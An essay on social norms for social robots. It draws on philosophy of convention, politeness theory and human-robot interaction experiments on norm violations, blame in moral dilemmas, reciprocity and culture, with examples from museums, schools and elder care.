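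A printed label tells everyone the same thing, and people who dislike it can complain about it. A guide that adapts its conversation to each visitor could give one person a sympathetic account of the expedition and the next a critical one, without either finding out. It would be safer for the guide to keep to an account the museum has approved, say that the account is the museum's, and mention who disputes it and why. But where documents show that soldiers took an object by force, the guide would mislead visitors by presenting this as one opinion among several. Since visitors will take the robot's words as the museum's own, the museum has to decide what the robot should say, even if a model composes the sentences.

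The table below sets out the roles, the values that matter most in each and a typical norm conflict.

| Setting | Role | Leading values | Typical norm conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| School | Tutor | Learning, honesty, the child's confidence | Correct a mistake clearly, or spare the child in front of others |
| School | Peer | Learning, equality | Go along with the child's lesson, or point out that it is wrong |
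| Elder care | Companion | Wellbeing, human contact | Keep listening to a grieving person, or suggest calling the family |
| Elder care | Reminder | Health, autonomy | Repeat the reminder, or accept that the person said no |
| Museum | Tour guide | Fairness, access | Follow one visitor's interest, or keep the group together |
| Museum | Source of information | Truth, respect for those the history concerns | Keep to the museum's account, or report the objections to it |

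## Why does social interaction presuppose values and norms?

Norm conflicts arise in schools, elder care and museums because people expect certain things of a tutor, a companion or a guide. A designer might hope to leave those expectations aside at first, build a robot that can talk and listen, and add manners later. That would be a mistake if Dignum and colleagues are right that social norms set "the necessary preconditions for individual interactions" and shape how people understand behaviour. The argument for this view has five steps:

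1. People who interact must each predict what the other will do and interpret what the other does.
2. To do so, they rely on shared expectations, including expectations about what each of them ought to do.
3. Shared expectations about what people ought to do, when enough people act on them, amount to social norms.
4. Norms serve values, and people use the values to apply the norms to new cases.
5. A machine that takes part in social interaction must therefore act in line with the norms of the people it deals with, and with the values behind them.

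### From prediction to norms

A person is harder to predict than a falling stone because what people do often depends on what they think others will do. Suppose a visitor and a guide robot are both about to speak. Each scores 1 if one speaks and the other listens, and 0 if both speak or both wait. The two good outcomes have the same scores, so neither party can use the scores to decide whether to speak or listen. If each decided by tossing a coin, they would fail half the time.

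The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) how people solve such problems. If visitors have usually spoken first, everyone expects them to speak first again, which gives the visitor a reason to speak and the guide a reason to wait. For Lewis, a regularity is a convention when everyone in a group follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. It must also solve a coordination problem that another regularity could have solved, and all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

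Lewis's theory, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view in philosophy, does not require people to agree to a convention, either explicitly or tacitly. It therefore avoids a puzzle about language that W. V. Quine raised, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" People would need a language before they could agree on the conventions of language. On Lewis's theory, a robot could fit into a convention without having agreed to it, as long as it did what visitors expected.

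These expectations are so far only predictions, but people also hold one another to them, and the sociologist Erving Goffman helps to explain why. In *The Interaction Order* (1983), he compared the ground rules of face-to-face encounters to the rules of a game, a traffic code or the syntax of a language. Such rules cover even small matters like how close to stand to someone while talking and how loudly to speak, two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), Goffman also argued that people who present themselves as a certain kind of person make a moral demand on others to treat them accordingly, and must themselves live up to the part. A robot that stands at the entrance to a gallery and offers tours presents itself as a guide. Visitors will then feel entitled to ask it the way, and if it ignores them they will be annoyed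 as well as surprised.

Expectations about what people ought to do matter most when people want different things. A visitor may want to ask a guide a tenth question, while the people behind her want her to stop. Bicchieri argues that a social norm can turn such a conflict into a coordination problem, because people are then willing to do their part if they expect enough others to do theirs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* describes shared norms as the source of people's reciprocal expectations about what they should do.

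Acting together adds obligations of its own. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert's best-known example is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to call them back, and neither may simply wander off. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. Similarly, if a robot guiding a tour drove off to recharge halfway round, the group would have grounds for complaint. It is doubtful whether a robot can commit itself in Gilbert's sense, but somebody still owes the visitors an explanation, because they planned their afternoon around the tour.

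Interpretation depends on norms as well. Fischer, Seibt and colleagues, in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On*, point out that a greeting, unlike a chair or a rock, depends on how both people understand the act and on the societal norms that define what two people must do to greet each other. Without those norms, a robot that raises its arm would not be greeting anyone.

The philosopher Paul Grice made a similar point about speech in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Hearers work out what a speaker means by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and so saying things that suit the purpose of the conversation. Benotti and Blackburn, in *Polite Interactions with Robots*, give an example from recordings of one person directing another through a virtual world. The guide remarked that a cabinet was "back where you started", and the follower asked whether to go back the same way. The remark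 only described a location, but the follower took it as an instruction, because a cooperative guide would have no other reason to mention the cabinet.

A robot can follow a norm without taking account of the value behind it. Ribino and Lodato, of Italy's National Research Council, describe norms as behavioural expressions of abstract values such as politeness and honesty. In their example, a robot goes to a post office to collect a packet. It apologises to someone it bumps into, sits down on a free chair, and gets up when an elderly person arrives, because it has a norm about giving up seats. This is polite, but the robot never needed the chair, because it does not get tired. If it also considered the reason for the norm, that standing is hard on some people, it would leave the chair free in the first place.

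### Social practices

If a visitor and a robot had to work all this out afresh at every meeting, they would have little time for the exhibits. But most encounters follow what social scientists call a social practice, an accepted way of doing something that people share and repeat. *Social rules for agent systems* (2020) argues that practices simplify an otherwise very complex life by providing standard patterns of interaction. In *Interactions as Social Practices* (2018), the computer scientist Frank Dignum turned the idea into a formal model for robots and software agents. The model is a compromise between following a fixed script and deliberating freely about every move. His example is a lecture, but the model's four parts also describe a guided tour.

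| Part of the practice | What it contains | In a guided tour |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Roles, people, objects and where they are | A guide, visitors, exhibits, a route |
| Meaning | The purposes of actions, the values they promote, and what counts as what | Following the guide counts as joining the tour |
| Expectations | The usual order of events, norms, optional moves, how it starts and ends | The guide starts, and visitors don't talk over the guide |
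| Activities | Possible actions and the abilities they require | Explaining, pointing, asking, walking |

*Social Practices* (2022), a fuller formalisation, treats the expectations as the most central part, because each participant plans around the events they expect.

Dignum's definition of purpose shows how a practice helps people interpret one another. An action has a purpose in a context if the participants commonly believe that anyone who performs it there wants a certain result and expects the action to bring it about. Raising a hand therefore has one purpose in a classroom and another at an auction. To understand a raised hand, a robot needs to know which practice it is taking part in, which is usually easier than working out what someone is thinking. When two contexts apply, the more specific one takes priority in Dignum's model. During a school tour, the robot should treat a raised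 hand as a pupil's request to speak, even if other visitors raise their hands only to take photographs.

The model also separates what people usually do from what they ought to do. A strategy states who does what and when; for example, visitors walk clockwise when the gallery is busy. A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it, and a rule adds a penalty. Dignum stresses that practices grow from the bottom up and create expectations that people may not meet, so the robot still has to cope with a visitor who walks off mid-sentence.

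### A short conversation in a museum

A woman walks up to a guide robot in a museum, stops about a metre away and says, "Excuse me." She relies on the norm that a guide on duty responds to visitors. The robot turns its head towards her and says, "Hello. How can I help?" It follows the norm that someone who responds to another person shows that they are listening and lets the other person say what they want.

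A visitor points at a dodo skeleton and asks a robot, "Is that real?" The robot uses a norm of relevance to work out what she means. She can see that the object exists, so she must be asking whether the bones came from a bird. "Most of it," says the robot. "The skull is a cast." Her question obliges the robot to answer, and a norm of truthfulness limits what it can say. A plain "yes" would have been nearly true, but it would have left her with a false belief about the skull.

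A visitor asks a robot, "Is there anywhere to sit?" and it replies, "There's a bench round the corner, by the whales." The robot is following the norm of helping people with what they are trying to do, since "yes" would have been true but useless. Because the visitor assumes that the robot follows this norm, she also infers that the bench is open to visitors. If the robot's schedule showed that the whale room was closed, its answer could be accurate and still mislead her.

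"Thanks," she says, and half turns away. The robot says, "You're welcome," and stops. It follows the norm that thanks can end a conversation, which protects her freedom to leave. If it went on to describe the whales, she would have to listen or walk away while it talked, and many people would find that awkward even with a machine.

### Does it matter that the robot is only simulating?

One might object that this conversation was not a social interaction. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot much as they treat a puppet. On their account, people see a machine, take it as a depiction of a character, and then pretend to interact with that character. If Clark and Fischer are right, the robot's norms might belong only to the character, just as Hamlet's killing of Polonius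 is a crime only within the play.

Some of Clark and Fischer's evidence is hard to explain otherwise. A robot called Smooth offered water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" One of them raised her glass and answered "Cheers", then talked about the robot to her companions in Danish, a language it had not used. They note that talking about a person like this in front of them would be very impolite. People also vary in their willingness to join in. In a study of children and teenagers, 97% returned a robot's greeting and offer of a handshake. In the lobby of a Danish concert hall, 78% returned Smooth's greeting, and in a laboratory study only 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's.

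These findings show that people do not feel bound to treat a robot as they would treat a person, but it does not follow that a robot may treat people as it likes. The woman with the glass owed Smooth no courtesy, but Smooth or its owners could still have wronged her by handing her dirty water. Clark and Fischer (2023) insist in *On depicting social agents*, their reply to critics, that people have real experiences with depicted characters and accomplish real things with them, including exchanging real information. If a depicted guide gives a visitor wrong directions, the visitor can actually end up at the wrong exit.

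Clark and Fischer also explain who is answerable for what a robot does, by comparing it to a server in a bakery, who acts on the bakery's authority. A customer cheated by the server would blame the server but hold the bakery legally responsible. On this view, a museum still has its duties to visitors when it speaks to them through a robot. This seems the best answer to the objection, because it does not depend on what kind of thing the robot is.

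The philosopher Johanna Seibt rejects the comparison with fiction. In *Towards an ontology of simulated social interaction* (2017), she distinguishes five ways of simulating or partly realising a social process: approximating, displaying, mimicking, imitating and replicating. Counting full realisation, a robot could carry out each process in an interaction in at least six ways. If a greeting consisted of three processes, there would be at least 216 combinations, so asking whether the greeting was real or simulated is too crude. *Sociomorphing, Not Anthropomorphizing* adds that people often perceive a robot's actual, non-human social capacities instead of projecting imaginary human ones onto it.

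Seibt (2023), in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing*, argues against Clark and Fischer that a rescue robot can issue commands as someone's representative, "but not as Hamlet". Another reply, *Who's there?*, points out that people also have limited social competence and that all social interaction involves depicting roles. That is true of a waiter on his first day, but he still differs from a robot waiter because he can be ashamed of a mistake and answer for it himself.

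Robots already have some basic capacities for social coordination, but Seibt concedes to the sceptics that they can currently only simulate others, including the understanding of social norms. The presupposition argument requires only that a robot act in accordance with norms, which is a weaker condition than understanding them. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper, for example, acts in accordance with a duty without acting from it, because he charges everyone a fair price only to protect his business.

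The difference matters in cases that nobody planned for. A robot that lowers its voice in the reading room only because its map marks the room as quiet will talk at full volume beside a sleeping baby in the café. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) propose that robots working as social partners need a capacity to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. They argue that in people this capacity is sensitive to context and continually updated. A robot could have this capacity without caring whether anyone sleeps. Benotti and Blackburn found that standard planning methods could handle 58 of the 77 polite or indirect expressions they studied, so software can often work out what a polite speaker wants without understanding why people are polite.

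### Would regularities be enough?

Perhaps a robot needs only good statistics about what people do, not norms. In a commentary on Clark and Fischer's paper, the philosophers Walter Veit and Heather Browning point out that people can predict a robot the way most people predict a lift, by assuming that it will behave as designed. Lewis's definition of convention mentions only behaviour, beliefs and preferences, not what anyone ought to do. *Convention for One Thought* argues that one person can have conventions, which coordinate that person's past and future selves. For example, someone who always leaves their keys in the same bowl has solved a coordination problem without anyone else expecting anything of them.

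This objection is partly right, since a robot may need only a reliable regularity for nodding, passing on the left or letting visitors speak first. But Guala argues in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions* that philosophers should test Lewis's theory against empirical data, and that the theory misses important aspects of real-world conventions because it leaves out normativity. Lewis thought that conventions usually become norms, since a person who breaks one lets down others who reasonably relied on it.

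Statistics also fail a robot when common behaviour differs from proper behaviour. If most visitors stroke a marble lion despite a sign telling them not to, a robot that copied them would invite the rest to stroke it too. The robot would also have trouble with apologies. A man who bumps into someone and says sorry is acknowledging that he should have looked where he was going, and a record of how often people collide doesn't show that. A robot could learn from data that apologies follow collisions, but to tell which collisions call for one, it would also have to learn when people are blamed or excused, which means learning the norm.

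### Which norms, and are they good ones?

The argument does not show which norms a robot should follow. Conventions, as Lewis defines them, are arbitrary, since a different one would have worked as well. A norm can also make encounters run smoothly without being a good one. For example, if everyone in a town expected guides to answer men before women, a robot guide that did so would be easy to predict and interpret. Goffman warned that people go along with the interaction order for many reasons, so their compliance does not prove that they would resist a change to it. Dignum's model does not show which norms a robot should follow either, because for simplicity it treats social practices as given and fixed.

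Some norms are hard to do without. If speakers lied as often as they told the truth, nobody could learn anything from what they said, so any community that talks needs some presumption of truthfulness. It also needs some way to take turns and keep to the point. These requirements are minimal, and a robot could meet them while being rude to the person it is talking to.

Designers need to start from values to choose among the many norms that would work. Fischer and colleagues recommend asking which interactions are worth preserving or increasing before asking what a robot could do. They propose that "social robots may only do what humans should but cannot do". They admit that this maxim is far from clear-cut and intend it to start a debate. A museum that followed the maxim could more easily justify a robot that gives tours in languages its guides do not speak than one that takes over the tours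 they already give.

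## Should a robot follow human norms or norms of its own?

Museums, schools and care homes already have norms for their staff, so the simplest plan would be to give a robot the norms of whoever normally does its job. A robot guide would then behave like a good human guide, and a care robot like a good nurse. Some researchers disagree because they think a robot is a different kind of partner and needs norms of its own. Robots could also share some human norms and not others, but then someone has to decide which. Researchers have not settled the question. *Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* surveys researchers and summarises a session in which they discussed it.

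### People or dogs as the model

The main argument for human norms is based on what people will expect of robots. Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz list the moral capacities that people expect of one another, such as judging right and wrong, making moral decisions and talking about them. They argue that people will expect social robots to have at least some of these capacities, and that all of them depend on having a system of norms. Another advantage of human norms is that visitors and patients already know them.

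Drawing on ethology, the study of animal behaviour, Miklósi, Korondi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ethorobotics* that engineers should stop trying to make robots as human as possible and design each one for a niche, meaning a particular function in a particular environment. Their model is the dog, which has lived with people for at least 18,800 years. Dogs guide blind people, search for survivors and keep their owners company without looking or thinking like humans. On this view, people and robots should relate to each other as two species do, and a robot becomes a person's companion only through what they do together.

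The comparison with dogs gives only limited support for separate norms. Miklósi and colleagues want robots to be socially competent, which by their definition means behaving as others expect and keeping to the group's rules. A family doesn't expect its dog to say thank you, but it does expect the dog to follow family rules such as not stealing food or biting guests. The comparison is also weakest for decisions about what to say, because dogs don't talk. These make up most of the ethical decisions social robots face, such as whether to tell Bob that his father ordered a pizza.

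A human norm can also be worth keeping when its original reason no longer applies. Miklósi and colleagues point out that a robot with all-round vision would not need to turn its head to follow someone's gaze, and they expect it to behave differently as a result. But a robot guide that turns its head towards a visitor also shows her that it is listening, so it would still have a reason to turn, though only for her benefit.

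### When robots break social norms

In a University of Waterloo thesis, *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, Lawrence (2023) reviewed 69 studies of how people respond when robots follow or break social norms. The review later appeared in a journal as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). People generally found norm-following robots more acceptable, trustworthy and effective. The studies dealt mainly with how robots move, how close they come to people and how they communicate. The findings are therefore more about manners than ethics, partly because Lawrence left out work that was mainly about morality.

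In two of the 69 studies, however, following social norms did not reliably make a robot seem more socially intelligent. In another, people found a robot less intrusive if it waited for a lift at a fixed spot outside the queue. This makes sense because people queue to share out waiting, which they all dislike, and a robot doesn't mind going last. But if the robot were carrying a patient's medicine, the patient would bear the delay, so the robot should probably queue like everyone else.

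Lawrence and several colleagues also ran an experiment. Sixty people aged 18 to 41 each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each side had five turns, and the players believed that every object they found would earn them two dollars. For half of the players, the robot broke a norm on each of its last four turns:

- It rammed two boxes marked "Fragile" to reach an object behind them.
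- It ran over its time and used up part of the player's turn.
- It made a loud noise, although the experimenters had asked for quiet.
- It took a cup from the player's collection and counted it as its own.

For the other half, the robot gave up when it could not reach or find an object. Hidden operators controlled part of its behaviour in both groups. Afterwards, the players filled in questionnaires, with these average scores:

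| Measure (possible range) | Robot followed the norms | Robot broke the norms | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (5–25) | 14.65 | 12.57 | .046 |
| Discomfort (6–30) | 11.55 | 14.80 | .0025 |
| Enjoyment (9–45) | 37.58 | 35.03 | .042 |
| Competence (5–25) | 18.94 | 17.87 | .183 |
| Warmth (5–25) | 13.23 | 13.30 | .933 |

The difference in discomfort is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, while the differences in trust and enjoyment are about 0.5 and only just significant. *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), an article on the same experiment, reports that players saw the robot as less competent when it violated norms, but in the thesis that difference was not significant. Players may have thought the robot rude rather than clumsy, since it announced what it was doing and achieved its goal.

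The players also wore sensors, which produced usable data for 25 of them. Skin conductance rises when people are aroused, for example by stress. It peaked significantly more often during all four violations than while the same people were reading quietly, but there was no such increase in the group with the well-behaved robot. Heart rate variability did not differ significantly between the violations and quiet reading. Skin conductance alone cannot show that people were reacting to a broken norm, because a crash or a loud noise would startle almost anyone. The stolen cup is better evidence of such a reaction, and players also rated it as clearly severe.

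Another difficulty is that the norm-breaking robot usually won, by a single object, while players usually beat the well-behaved one. Losing may explain part of the drop in enjoyment, and perhaps in trust. Competition may also have made people react more strongly than they would at home. A single session can't show whether people would get used to a rude robot or like it less over time, which matters a great deal for a robot that lives with someone.

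Every player faced a robot, so the experiment shows that people mind when a robot breaks human norms, but not whether they mind as much as they would if a person did. Studies in Lawrence's thesis that did include a human had mixed results. Haring and colleagues found that people reacted more strongly to a robot that cheated at rock-paper-scissors than to a human who did. But Joosse and colleagues found that people did more to compensate when a human entered their personal space than when a robot did. When Korman and colleagues showed people videos of a robot littering or jumping a queue, viewers tended to dismiss the behaviour as unintentional or implausible. Perhaps people judge a robot much as they judge a person when it takes something from them, but more leniently when the offence lies mostly in what a person would have meant by it.

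### Moral norms in dilemmas

Research on moral norms has relied mostly on short written stories. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of judgment that readers make about these stories. A norm judgment is about what someone may or should do, and people can make it before anything happens. People make a blame judgment afterwards, and they also consider the person's intentions and reasons, and whether the person could have acted otherwise.

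The best-known vignette is a version of the trolley problem. A runaway train in a mine will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In 2015, Malle and colleagues reported that Americans blamed the robot more than the repairman for letting the four die. People also found it more permissible for the robot to sacrifice the one, according to the summary of the results in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. Robots seemed to have a moral norm of their own, which required them to save the greater number.

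The evidence for a separate norm has weakened since then. Komatsu and colleagues reanalysed one of the original experiments, which had 127 participants. The sacrifice was judged permissible by 73.5% for the robot and 65.4% for the human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In later American replications, unpublished when they wrote, the norms for humans and robots were indistinguishable. *AI in the Sky* reports a similar result for a military dilemma. More than 80% of participants said the agent should launch a missile, whether the agent was a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents.

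The difference in blame has held up better, though it is small. In the second of two new experiments, Komatsu and colleagues analysed answers from 712 people in Japan and 422 in the United States. This time, the agent could save the four miners only by opening a chute, which would drop another worker to his death. People blamed the robot and the human about equally for opening it (42.4 and 41.2 on a slider from no blame to the most blame possible), but they blamed the robot more for leaving it shut (23.7 against 14.3). That second difference was not significant among the Americans alone.

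The effect also depends on details that should not affect a moral norm. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz added drawings to the story and found the usual pattern of blame for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. They also mention studies in which the pattern disappeared when the wording stressed the victims' plight. It would be hard to justify programming two robots to make different life-and-death decisions because one looks more human.

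Other experiments have found no difference or the reverse. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu found that people judged a human's and a robot's choices similarly wrong. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which average ratings of morality and wrongness were the same for a human and an AI. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), people rated a human's and a robot's actions as almost equally wrong, but blamed the robot somewhat less in most conditions. In *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?*, people also considered a humanoid robot less blameworthy than a human for its choices. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* calls the evidence on blame mixed and strongly dependent on context. These studies suggest that people mostly apply the same norms to humans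 and robots in such dilemmas, and that the main difference is in how much they blame each.

One plausible reason is that people find it easier to excuse humans than robots. Most readers can imagine standing at the switch and being unable to kill a man, but they can't easily imagine a robot's hesitation. *AI in the Sky* adds that people less readily see artificial agents as part of social structures that could justify their actions. A pilot, for example, can appeal to a chain of command in a way that a drone's software hardly can. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) reports that researchers concluded from more than 80 experiments that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

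Yet people judge a robot by whom it saves as well as by how many. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports experiments with 3,752 participants in total, about an accident in which a rescuer could save either one innocent victim or the two people who had caused it. People judged a robot more favourably if it saved the innocent victim. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes related work in which people accepted either choice from a human lifeguard but thought it bad for a robot to save the two who were at fault. People seem to allow a human more discretion than a robot.

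For care robots, the most useful comparison comes from *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, which found that people accepted a human's decision to force medication on a patient but rejected the same decision by a machine, even when the circumstances and consequences were identical. They did allow both human and robot nurses to disobey an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If Abe refused a pill and his son Bob told the care robot, Robin, to make him swallow it, many people would probably support Robin in declining, though they might accept a human nurse sometimes insisting.

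When a robot gives advice, different norms may apply to the robot and to the person it advises. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021) describes a robot advising a human coworker at the switch. The robot could recommend doing nothing, because people often blame a human less for that, or recommend switching the train, because people would expect that of a robot. It should surely start from the norms for the human, who will have to act on the advice and answer for it. Social robots affect people mostly through talk, so they are likely to advise someone at the switch far more often than they control it themselves.

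Vignettes have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Nobody is in danger, the reader has never met the robot, and readers picture different machines. A quarter of the Americans who read about a robot in the chute experiment also rejected it as a target of moral judgment, for instance because it was only following its program. Komatsu and colleagues left these people out when they compared blame, so their figures cover only readers willing to judge a robot. People's judgments of an advanced robot in a mine are weak evidence of how Abe would feel about a real one that had just refused to order his supper.

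### Returning a robot's deference

People are more likely to take advice from someone who has taken theirs. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, tested whether this norm of reciprocity also holds with iCub, a humanoid robot. Participants saw two red dots flash on a tablet and estimated the distance between them. They then saw the robot's estimate and could move their own answer towards it. On alternate turns the robot made the final decision, and the researchers programmed it to move either a long way towards the participant's estimate or hardly at all. A second group did the same task with a computer instead of the robot.

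People lost confidence in the robot's competence when it followed their advice, perhaps because it seemed uncertain. But they were unwilling to show a deferential robot their low opinion of it, which Zonca and colleagues interpret as a sign of reciprocity. Because the experiment compared the robot only with a computer, we don't know whether participants would have treated a person better. They met the robot, iCub, beforehand but could not see it during the task, so people may also behave differently face to face.

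In another study in Lawrence's review, participants gave more back to a robot that returned what it received. People therefore seem to reciprocate with robots in how they act, at least in games with low stakes, but not necessarily in what they believe. A robot tutor that gives way to a pupil out of politeness could lose her confidence in it without her ever saying so. Giving way might also leave her worse off. In the dot experiment, participants on average rated themselves as more accurate than their partner, although the partner was more accurate than every participant.

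### Culture and age

Culture affects some expectations of robots more than others. In Lawrence's review, politeness improved people's view of a robot across cultures and languages. Preferences about a robot's appearance, behaviour and uses varied between cultures, but preferences about its autonomy and the user's control over it did not. One study found that Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to trust a robot that made its recommendations implicitly. A robot guide that only hints that the gallery is about to close might therefore suit tourists from one culture but confuse those from another.

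The chute experiment shows that a norm can vary between countries while blame follows the same pattern. In Japan, 50.6% of participants thought it permissible for the robot to open the chute, and 39.7% thought it permissible for the human. In the United States, the figures were 54.8% and 56.8%. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that norms reflect a community's traditions, whereas people assign blame using more general ways of thinking about causes and intentions. But the two groups differed in more than nationality, since the Japanese participants were students with an average age of 21 and the Americans were online workers with an average age of 37.

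*Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed the diversity of participants in human-robot interaction research because there was evidence of extensive sampling bias in many fields that study people. Participants' ages, for example, can differ widely between studies. Nobody in the scavenger hunt was over 41, while the people who tried the companion robot BOCCO emo in Tokyo had an average age of 82. A student may laugh when a robot misses its turn or mishears a sentence, but an older person who relies on it for company or reminders may need it to notice and correct the mistake.

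### Which norms carry over

The evidence best fits the middle position, and it is useful to sort the norms by whom they protect. Norms that protect the person facing the robot mostly apply to robots too. People want a robot to leave their things alone, respect their turn, keep a suitable distance and not disturb them, and they are uncomfortable when it does otherwise. Their reasons have little to do with what the robot is, since a player loses a cup whether a robot or a human takes it. The evidence for these everyday norms comes from short, real encounters. The evidence for moral norms comes mainly from stories, but there too people mostly expect the same of robots and humans.

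Norms that protect the person acting carry over to robots much less. A human worker is entitled to a place in the queue, some sympathy for hesitating over a terrible choice and some discretion when either option is defensible. People seem reluctant to extend these allowances to a robot, which, as far as they can see, has no comfort or conscience. They also appear to withhold from robots some of the authority they give to professionals, such as a nurse's power to override a refusal.

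A designer could therefore begin with the norms of the human role, drop those that exist only for the worker's sake, and set stricter limits wherever the robot would act against someone's will. Robin would then be as discreet and considerate as a good nurse but have less power to insist. Abe and Bob should try this version of Robin for some months, because people's first reactions to a robot don't reliably predict what they will want from it once they live with it.

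## How should a robot make conversation, refuse a request and object to a wrong?

A care robot with a good nurse's manners but little power to insist must rely mostly on words. If Abe ignores his pills, Robin can remind him, give a reason or suggest a better time, and whether he listens may depend on how Robin words it. Wording matters even more when a robot has to refuse a request or tell someone they have done wrong. Philosophers and linguists worked out norms for such talk long before anyone needed them for machines, and roboticists have since tested which norms suit a robot.

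### Making conversation

Grice's theory that hearers assume a speaker is cooperating comes with four maxims, which spell out what cooperation involves. A robot could break any of them:

- **Quantity:** say as much as the conversation requires, and no more. A visitor asks where the toilets are, and the robot answers, "In this building."
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for. A child asks what colour a dinosaur was, and the robot answers, "Green," though nobody knows.
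- **Relation:** be relevant. A resident mentions that her chest hurts, and the robot offers her a quiz.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly. A robot tells a resident, "Take the white one after the other one, but have lunch before that."

People also break the maxims on purpose and expect listeners to work out why. If a girl shows her teacher a poem and the teacher says only that her handwriting is neat, she will conclude that the poem is poor. A robot tutor could hurt her in the same way by accident if its designers had programmed it to praise handwriting whenever it had nothing else to say.

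Schwellenbach (2025) argues in *Revising and extending Gricean maxims* that Grice's maxims are about what people expect of one another, although their imperative form makes them read like advice on how to talk efficiently. The revised version lists five expectations: truthfulness, relevance, informativeness, clarity and social conformity. Many linguists have merged some of Grice's maxims or made truthfulness a precondition for the rest, but Schwellenbach argues that each expectation can fail while the others hold. A mother who spells out "chocolate" in front of her two-year-olds is truthful, relevant and informative, but deliberately unclear. A care robot might likewise give a nurse a room number instead of a name when other residents can hear.

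Social conformity, the new item, means that a remark suits the culture, the register (the style of speech that belongs to a setting) and the person. Schwellenbach distinguishes it from politeness with the example of a guest in a traditional Cologne pub who orders the beer of the rival city, Düsseldorf. The waiter offers a stock cube dissolved in water instead. Locals would expect this, though a stranger might find it rude.

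Conformity can even matter more than truthfulness. The linguist Jenny Thomas taught at a Russian university where the rector blamed every teacher for missing a target, although the students had spent six weeks bringing in the potato harvest. Her colleagues solemnly accepted the criticism as a formality. Thomas politely said that she was not to blame, and her colleagues were offended for months. A robot that always put truth first would make the same mistake. Whether a robot may ever put something else ahead of truth is a question about deception.

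The fifth expectation is mainly a reminder for designers to find out what local people consider appropriate, since the principle doesn't specify it. Schwellenbach also points out that hearers understand a deliberate breach better if they recognise it as deliberate, which is why people smile or roll their eyes when they are being ironic. Many robots cannot make these expressions convincingly, so someone who hears a robot make the waiter's joke may well conclude that it has broken down.

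### Politeness and face

In *Politeness* (1987), Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson explained politeness in terms of face, Goffman's word for the public self-image that people try to keep up. Positive face is the wish for other people's approval, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. A robot that corrects a pupil threatens her positive face by making her look less clever. A robot that reminds a resident to take his pills threatens his negative face by telling him what to do, and perhaps his positive face too, by implying that he forgets things.

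Brown and Levinson proposed that the weight of such a threat, W, is a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. The values below are only illustrative and assume that each runs from 1 to 5.

| Act | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot tutor corrects a pupil's sum | 2 (they meet weekly) | 1 (she has little power over a tutor) | 3 (nobody likes being wrong) | 6 |
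| A care robot reminds a resident to take his pills | 1 (they share a home) | 4 (the robot works for him) | 2 (he expects it) | 7 |
| The same robot tells him he needs a wash | 1 | 4 | 5 (the subject is embarrassing) | 10 |

The reminder about pills is a smaller imposition than the correction, but it needs slightly more tact because the robot is telling its employer what to do.

The greater the weight, the more a speaker should soften the message. Brown and Levinson describe four strategies, from bluntest to softest. A speaker can be blunt, or "bald on record", and say, "Take your pills." With positive politeness, the speaker appeals to friendship or a common purpose: "Let's get those pills out of the way." With negative politeness, the speaker apologises or leaves a choice: "Sorry to interrupt, but would you like to take your pills now?" With an off-record remark, the speaker only hints: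 "It's two o'clock already."

The formula has no term for urgency, but a robot should tell a man directly that the floor in front of him is wet. It also has no term for an audience, though a correction hurts more in front of classmates. Tactful wording can also be misunderstood. A resident with a poor memory may take "It's two o'clock already" as a remark about the time rather than a reminder to take his pill. If he cannot safely miss the pill, the robot should be clear, even if that means being less tactful.

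*What a Thing to Say!* (Mott, Fanganello and Williams, 2024) cites evidence that people expect to have more power over a robot than over a human in the same role. If so, P is higher for a robot tutor than for a human tutor, and the robot needs more tact to make the same correction.

Benotti and Blackburn looked for the four strategies in part of the SCARE corpus, a public collection of recordings of one person directing another through a virtual world. The speakers were friends of equal standing, playing a game and short of time, so all three terms in the formula were low. Even so, they were blunt in only 48 of the 125 face-threatening remarks. They used positive politeness in 32, negative politeness in 31 and hints in 14. The softening was often slight, such as saying "we" instead of "you", or asking whether the other player could see a button before telling him to press it.

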